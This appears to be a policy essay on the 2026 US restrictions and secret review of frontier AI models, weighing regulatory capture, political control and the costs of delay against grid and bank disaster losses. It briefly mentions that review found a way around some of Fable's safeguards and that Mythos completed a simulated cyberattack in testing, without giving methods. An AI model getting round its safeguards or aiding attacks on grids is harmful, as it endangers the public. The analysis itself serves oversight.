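Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" and said OpenAI had made "many changes," which he didn't specify, after talks with officials.

| Model | First release | Restriction | General availability | What review is known to have found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
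| Fable 5 | June 9, to the public | Withdrawn June 12 | June 9–12, and again from July 1 | A way around some safeguards; its seriousness is in dispute |
| Mythos 5 | June 9, to selected partners | Withdrawn June 12; partly restored June 26 | Not part of the June or July releases | The same underlying model as Fable, with fewer safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, to about 20 approved customers | Limited at the government's request | July 9 | "Many changes", which OpenAI didn't specify |

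Officials were concerned about hacking, and neither company described testing how its model would perform in a grid control room or a bank's payment system. The closest connection to grids and banks is Anthropic's proposed scale for rating such workarounds, which gives an attack that devastates either one as an example of the most severe class. So the review might have helped prevent an AI-enabled attack, but not a failure of AI used to operate a grid or bank.

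### A framework that nobody published

On August 4, officials met companies at the White House to discuss the voluntary framework that the June order required. The officials didn't plan to publish it. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself, according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

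Nolan pieced together some of the framework's contents from people who knew about it. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by several officials, rather than one agency. During that time the model stays in a secure environment where even the developer's employees have limited access. If companies follow that rule, it would cover some of the internal use that a release rule misses.

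Open-weight models appear to be exempt. Nolan reports two opposite views of how this would affect competition. One is that the exemption helps smaller companies by sparing them a review, and the other is that customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Utilities and banks could strongly prefer closed models, since a cautious buyer would like to point to a federal review if something went wrong. The exemption would also cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

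ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. CBS News (2026) reported that it was still secret the next day, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same on October 13. It was unclear even which models the framework covered.

Trump and six companies signed a public but voluntary accord on September 29. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord includes independent audits and protections against AI entering systems it shouldn't. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

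### Was this capture or political control?

The June restrictions look more like political control than capture. Stigler's theory predicts rules that protect the leading companies, but these rules took products away from two of them. A small group of political appointees decided which models the public could use, without published criteria or a vote in Congress.

It is much less certain that they did it to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the decision was about safety or was an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. Anthropic also received a binding order after its launch, while OpenAI received a request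 before its own.

Other facts suggest a real concern about safety. OpenAI had no comparable public feud with the administration and still had to limit its model. The first warning came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, which had a financial reason to want Fable to succeed. Officials lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic changed its safeguards. The evidence is at least as consistent with frightened officials improvising as with revenge. But officials seeking revenge could have sent the same letter, and nothing in the procedure would have revealed their motive.

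The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, worries more that secrecy could let officials give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other. They could also favor one bank over a competitor, or refuse access to a utility whose executives had criticized the president. The favored company could then find and fix its software flaws first.

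Other events that summer created some of the conditions for capture. At the end of June, Anthropic promised to have its staff work alongside government evaluators, give the evaluators computing power, and draft an industry standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Before GPT-5.6 came out in July, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions while CAISI tested the model. In August, officials discussed the framework privately with a handful of companies. The companies' help may make the tests better, and a center as small as CAISI probably can't do without it. But it could also make examiners depend on the companies they examine, as the FAA depended on Boeing.

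None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test yet, because nobody has shown that the framework favors the large companies at the public's expense. That would be hard to show while the framework is secret. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with officials. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility could have endangered Anthropic's plan to go public. Such a company may give officials what they want without any change in the law, so political control and closeness to industry can grow together.

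### Safeguards and how well they have worked

Published standards are the most obvious protection against political control. When the rules specify how steeply an airplane must climb, for example, an official has little to bargain over. The government has a fair reason to keep its exact hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to pass them, but it could still publish the threshold and the result.

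Publication protects less well against capture. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 federal rules for a 2006 paper and found that businesses had sent more than half of the public comments. Agencies also tended to change the final rules in the direction businesses wanted. Anyone can take part in an open process, but companies have more money to spend on it. The FAA also approved the 737 MAX despite having published standards, because it lacked the information to see that Boeing's design was dangerous.

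A deadline prevents officials from quietly burying an application. The FDA has had target dates for its drug reviews since 1992. In a 2008 study, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, which suggests that some reviews were rushed. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, an AI agency would need a way to extend a review for a stated reason.

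Appealing to a court worked in the Plan B case, but slowly. The FDA approved the drug for all ages two months after the judge's ruling, which was 12 years after campaigners first petitioned the agency in 2001. A frontier model can become outdated within months, so a developer would need a ruling within weeks. Film censorship offers a precedent. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film board had to decide promptly, go to court if it wanted to ban a film, and carry the burden of proof. It isn't settled whether releasing a model counts as speech, but Congress could write similar terms into a law on AI approval.

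The June letter offered much less protection. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions from the usual court review, so Anthropic would have had to rely on narrower arguments, such as that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it, whichever law the government uses. If these safeguards didn't apply under every law, an official who found an approval law too demanding could go back to export controls.

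Funding is a harder problem. If Congress funds the agency each year, politicians can threaten its budget, and if the companies fund it, the agency may come to depend on them. Before 2008, the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid 12 to 15 percent of the agency's income. Senate investigators found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years, but the agency took hardly any formal action before the bank failed. If five frontier developers funded an AI agency, each would pay an average of 20 percent of its income. A fee fixed by law would be safer than a negotiated one, as long as developers couldn't avoid it by choosing another regulator, as savings banks and their competitors could.

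After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who certify airplanes on the agency's behalf and made it illegal to put undue pressure on them. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganization had reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The law helped, but it didn't make these employees independent of Boeing.

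The best evidence for any safeguard may come from banking. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, on a schedule neither side chooses. In a 2014 study, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared their ratings of the same banks and found that the federal examiners were about twice as likely to lower a bank's rating. A second examiner with different loyalties therefore caught problems the first had let pass. CAISI could test an AI model's hacking ability while the federal grid and bank regulators separately tested the model in copies of a control room and a payment system. All three would still answer to the president, so this would protect better against capture than against political control.

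## What would delay cost, and what would it save?

Even an agency that no company or politician controlled would need time to examine each model, and people would have to do without harmless models in the meantime. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much danger the review removes and how much the public loses by waiting. Review pays if

r × L > B × d + C

where L is the loss from a disaster, r is the amount by which the review lowers the disaster's probability, B is the benefit the public forgoes each day, d is the number of days of delay, and C is the cost of the review itself.

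Suppose a disaster would cost $500 billion and a review lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The expected saving is 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million. A 30-day review then breaks even if waiting costs the public about $17 million a day. This leaves out the cost of the review itself (C), but a $10 million review would lower the break-even figure by only about $0.3 million a day.

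The answer changes in proportion to r:

| Cut in the probability of disaster (r) | Expected saving if L is $500 billion | Daily benefit at which a 30-day review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $17 million |
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $170 million |

Unfortunately, r is also the least known number in the formula, because nobody has good estimates of the three probabilities that are multiplied to get it. These are the chance that the model would lead to a disaster if nobody reviewed it, the chance that the review would reveal the danger, and the chance that acting on the result would prevent the disaster. If these are 1, 50 and 20 percent, r is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 percent. If the review would reveal the danger only 10 percent of the time, r falls to 0.02 percent and the break-even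 point to about $3.3 million a day.

American agencies often use this kind of calculation, called break-even analysis, when they can't measure a rule's benefits. The law professor Farber (2014) warns in *Breaking Bad* that it can make guesses look more reliable than they are. An agency that can't estimate a probability may not be able to reliably set limits on it either, and officials have a poor record of imagining rare disasters. Farber's examples include terrorists using airliners as weapons and a tsunami causing nuclear meltdowns.

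Farber also objects to asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose a 30-day delay costs $10 million a day, so r must be at least 0.06 percent for the review to break even. An expert is 90 percent sure that r is 0.01 percent but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent. The most likely value is too low to justify the review, but the average, about 0.11 percent, is high enough.

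### How much a disaster would cost

Real blackouts have cost far less than $500 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives a range of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States. The most frequently cited figure was the Energy Department's, about $6 billion, according to *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), a paper from ELCON, an association of large electricity users. With a loss of $6 billion and an r of 0.1 percent, a review would save $6 million. A 30-day review would then break even if delay cost $200,000 a day, and a review that cost $10 million to carry out would lose money even if the delay cost nothing.

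Estimates of the cost of the 2025 blackout in Spain differ by a factor of four. Spain's main business lobby put the loss at €1.6 billion, or 0.1 percent of the country's annual output, according to Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). The government's preliminary upper limit was half that, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used the bank's card payments and cash withdrawals to estimate a loss of less than €400 million. Spending fell by 34 percent on the day of the blackout, but people made up for about half of this drop over the next two days. Agencia Tributaria's *The April 28 blackout in daily sales*, which uses the tax agency's invoice records, also shows unusually high sales the next day.

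CaixaBank's figure is probably too low, because it assumes that investment and exports didn't suffer. But as the rebound shows, a blackout that lasts less than a day costs little for its size because many customers buy the same things later.

The Texas crisis of 2021 was much worse. In *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, Golding, Kumar and Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cite early estimates of its cost of $80 billion to $130 billion. They also made a narrower estimate from the value of the electricity that customers didn't receive. Utilities cut off about 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, or 987,000 megawatt-hours. At an average of roughly $4,400 per megawatt-hour, the loss was $4.3 billion.

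The gap is so wide partly because the larger figure includes damage to homes and water supplies. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021), a Texas state publication, describes that figure as the storm's cost, so it includes some damage that would have happened even if the power had stayed on. The smaller figure leaves out the deaths. According to Farber, US agencies then valued preventing one death at $9 million, so including the official toll of 246 would add about $2.2 billion.

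Golding and colleagues then calculated that preventing a $4.3 billion loss was worth up to $430 million a year, because Texas gets such cold about once a decade. They could take that frequency from weather records, but there is no similar record of blackouts caused by AI.

A blackout would have to last for weeks to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which hackers hide malware in the control rooms of American power plants and use it to destroy 50 of the nearly 700 generators in the targeted region. About 93 million people lose power, some of them for weeks. The US economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

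The report calls this attack improbable but treats it as a one-in-200-year event that insurers should be able to survive. If the chance is 0.5 percent a year, an r of 0.1 percent means that reviewing a single model would remove a fifth of the year's risk. That is a lot to expect, since attackers could use other models or, like the hackers in the 2015 scenario, no AI at all. But capable models may have raised the chance well above 0.5 percent since then.

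Lloyd's (2023) modeled an attack on a major payments system and estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. Its three levels of severity range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion in losses and have a combined probability of about 3.9 percent. Lloyd's says the probabilities cover five years, but it also equates 3.32 percent with one event in 30 years, which would make that figure an annual probability and the risk about five times as high. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that British government research also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

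A loss of $500 billion is plausible for an attack that destroys equipment or corrupts payments for a long time, but that figure is much too high for a bad demand forecast or a faulty update that engineers can correct within a day. The formula therefore favors reviewing models for hacking ability, which testers can measure, much more than reviewing them for the ordinary mistakes they might make in a control room.

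### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Better estimates of L would be cheap to get. In August 2026, the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter, with Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, proposed copying a program that the US government set up after the September 11 attacks (*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*).

Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate its cost. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier exercise involved an attack on nuclear plants, with losses of more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers in this market have had to take part since 2017, and the program costs $4 million to $7 million a year. The Treasury could do the same for AI by describing a model that helps criminals open circuit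 breakers in several states, or agents that drain deposits from a dozen banks in a morning.

Insured losses alone would be misleading. In the Lloyd's grid scenario, insurers pay $21 billion of the $243 billion, or about 9 percent, so the Treasury would also need to ask about losses that insurers don't cover.

Insurers also lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses, according to Econofact, and Anthropic warns in the filing for its share offering that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, counter that many people also thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001. Their argument is more persuasive for grids and banks than for less familiar dangers, because insurers already know what a week without electricity costs, whatever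 caused it. But insurers can price only the disasters that somebody thinks to describe, which the paper calls the central limitation of current risk analysis.

The exercise also would not provide an estimate of r, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the disaster has happened. A market might help estimate the probability of a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. If investors demanded an extra 2 percent a year to hold a bond that would become worthless after an AI-caused blackout, they would presumably think the annual chance of such a blackout was no more than about 2 percent. Finding r would still require knowing how much a review would lower that chance.

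### What grids and banks would lose by waiting

AI could also prevent blackouts, so delaying its release could cause the kind of deaths and financial losses that a review is meant to prevent. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives the example of the substation fire that closed Heathrow Airport for a day in 2025 and led to more than 1,300 canceled flights. An AI system could monitor a transformer for aging oil, worn insulation and overheating, and warn engineers before it failed. Better forecasts would also let operators keep fewer plants running in reserve. Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand.

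The possible benefit is large because outages are common. Power interruptions cost the United States about $80 billion a year, according to Berkeley Lab's *Study Estimates $80 Billion Annual Cost of Power Interruptions* (2005). The figure is two decades old but indicates the scale. If AI prevented 1 percent of this loss, it would save $800 million a year, or $2.2 million a day.

However, B is only the amount the new model adds to what utilities could already do. If existing AI prevents 1 percent of the loss and the new model would raise that to 1.1 percent, a day's delay costs the grid about $220,000.

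Much of this work doesn't need the newest general model. A program that predicts transformer faults needs good measurements from transformers more than it needs to be able to write essays or computer code. Dalrymple, who runs a British government research program on AI safety, wants narrow systems for each grid, with a mathematical proof that they will stay within safe limits. He would use frontier models to help make them. Holding back a frontier model could therefore slow the development of such tools, but those already in use would keep running.

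Utilities also take time to adopt new technology. If a utility needs six months to test a new model, a 30-day review moves the benefit from month six to month seven, which still loses a month's benefit. The utility could avoid that loss by starting its tests during the agency's review.

Fraud detection is similar. On the Risky Science Podcast, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz said that older predictive AI can already be very effective at flagging fraud if it has good historical data. He was talking about insurance claims, but banks have even more data of this kind. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion of check fraud in the 2024 fiscal year, before the frontier models of 2026 existed. A newer general model might recognize a scam from the wording of a message, where a conventional filter checks only the payment. Nobody seems to have published how much fraud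 it would catch that older filters miss, and we would need that figure to use the formula.

Finding software flaws is the clearest case for needing the newest model, because each generation finds some that earlier ones missed. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, writes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 271 bugs that his company fixed in a single release of Firefox. He argues that shutting down such models takes tools away from defenders, who outnumber attackers and cooperate better.

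His other numbers weaken the case for speed. By late May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and developers had patched 97 of them (6 percent). As he acknowledges, the shortage is of people who can check and repair the code. Finding flaws faster adds little while most of the known ones remain unpatched, and too many hurried repairs may have contributed to the bank outages of November.

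Mozilla found its bugs through early access, before any general release. If an agency lets defenders use a model during the review, they lose little, and the delay mostly hurts everyone else. But someone has to choose the defenders. Any list will include JPMorgan, but it may leave out a rural electric cooperative or a volunteer who maintains software that hundreds of utilities use.

Grids and banks account for only a small part of B, because a general-purpose model has many other users and a review would delay it for all of them. If 50 million people each gained 50 cents a day from having the new model instead of the old one, B would be $25 million, and the review with an r of 0.1 percent would cost more than it saved. The developer's lost sales are a poor estimate of B, since customers may switch to a competitor and lose very little. Those sales do matter to the developer, and Anthropic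 warns investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Anyone who counts the benefits to all users should also count all the disasters a review might prevent, including engineered pandemics. Preventing these might well justify a review. But protecting grids and banks would then be a side benefit, and the agency would have little reason to design its tests around them.

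### What economists learned from drug approval

Economists have argued about the same trade-off in medicine for more than 50 years. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16. He looked at whether doctors had tended to abandon new drugs after gaining experience with them, as one would expect if many didn't work. The pattern was about the same before and after 1962, so he concluded that the law had kept out few useless drugs and many useful ones. He estimated that it hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

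Critics disputed both Peltzman's use of sales to judge whether drugs work and his conclusion that useless drugs were rare. Sales show whether drugs work only if doctors can tell, and often they can't. The government reviewed drugs that had come onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's conclusion.

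The decline in new drugs also had causes other than the law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. New drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had not passed the same law. This suggests that regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug and that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, caused the rest of the increase.

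Later research had better data on delay. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and work faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm at no more than 56,000 years, based on the drugs that companies submitted in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is more than twice the highest estimate of the harm. But the FDA still had to approve every drug, so this is an argument for giving an agency enough staff, not for abolishing it.

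Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked in 2019 how strict the FDA should be. The usual standard for drug trials allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that the best figure for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, would be roughly ten times as high, because these patients have much more to lose from missing a good drug than from taking a useless one. By the same reasoning, an AI agency should spend less time reviewing a model that can only advise a utility's planners than one that can break into substations.

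The comparison with AI is limited in several ways. Philipson and colleagues could count drugs, patients and withdrawals, but no AI model is known to have blacked out a region, so there are no such blackouts to count. Drug injuries also occur one patient at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing a bad drug when they notice them, whereas most of the expected loss from an AI model could come from one very unlikely event. A hundred safe releases would provide little evidence about an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

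Each day of delay probably does less harm with AI than with drugs. A patient with an untreatable disease has no substitute for a new drug, and past delays in drug approval lasted years. Most people waiting for a new AI model can keep using the previous one, and most current proposals would delay release by weeks. But a year's delay, which a drug company could survive, might take up a model's entire commercial life.

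Refusing to approve a hacking model can't protect a country's power grid the way refusing to approve a dangerous drug can protect its patients, because the attacker may be using a foreign model.

### How long foreign models give a delay to work

In July 2026 The Economist judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best of the previous generation of American models. It expected Chinese companies to take longer to match Mythos, because they had fewer chips and American developers were making it harder to train competing models on their models' answers. But it thought these obstacles would delay them by only "months, or a year at most". In December the best open-weight models were still Chinese and some months behind.

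The nearest substitute for Mythos may be an American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Krikorian cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. He also notes that the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released new open models around the time of the June ban on Fable and Mythos, though he concedes this doesn't prove those models equal Mythos. The ban ended within three weeks, well before any foreign competitor was likely to catch up.

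Delaying a model's release protects a grid only until utilities finish their repairs or attackers get an equally good model elsewhere, whichever comes first. Suppose the repairs take 90 days and a comparable open model will appear in 180. Holding the American model back for 30 days removes 30 of the 90 days when the grid would be exposed, and holding it back for 90 removes them all. Each further day of delay deprives the public of the model's daily benefit, B, without making the grid any safer. If the open model appears after 20 days instead, only the first 20 days of delay are useful.

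Each useful day saves the daily chance of a disaster multiplied by L. If a publicly available model created a 1 in 200 chance per year of the $243 billion blackout for as long as the flaws remained open, each useful day would save $243 billion × 0.005 / 365, or about $3.3 million. A delay would be worthwhile only if the public lost less than that by waiting. If the chance were ten times as high, the limit would be $33 million a day. These savings depend on utilities having the model, or at least its list of flaws, during the delay. Otherwise, repairs start only when the delay ends, and attackers have as long to exploit the flaws as they would have had without it.

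Permanently refusing a model could leave the grid less safe. Once an open model of similar ability appeared, attackers could use it freely, while law-abiding American utilities would still lack the refused model. An agency that blocked a model for its hacking ability would therefore need to monitor foreign releases and give defenders access to the blocked model before attackers had an equivalent.
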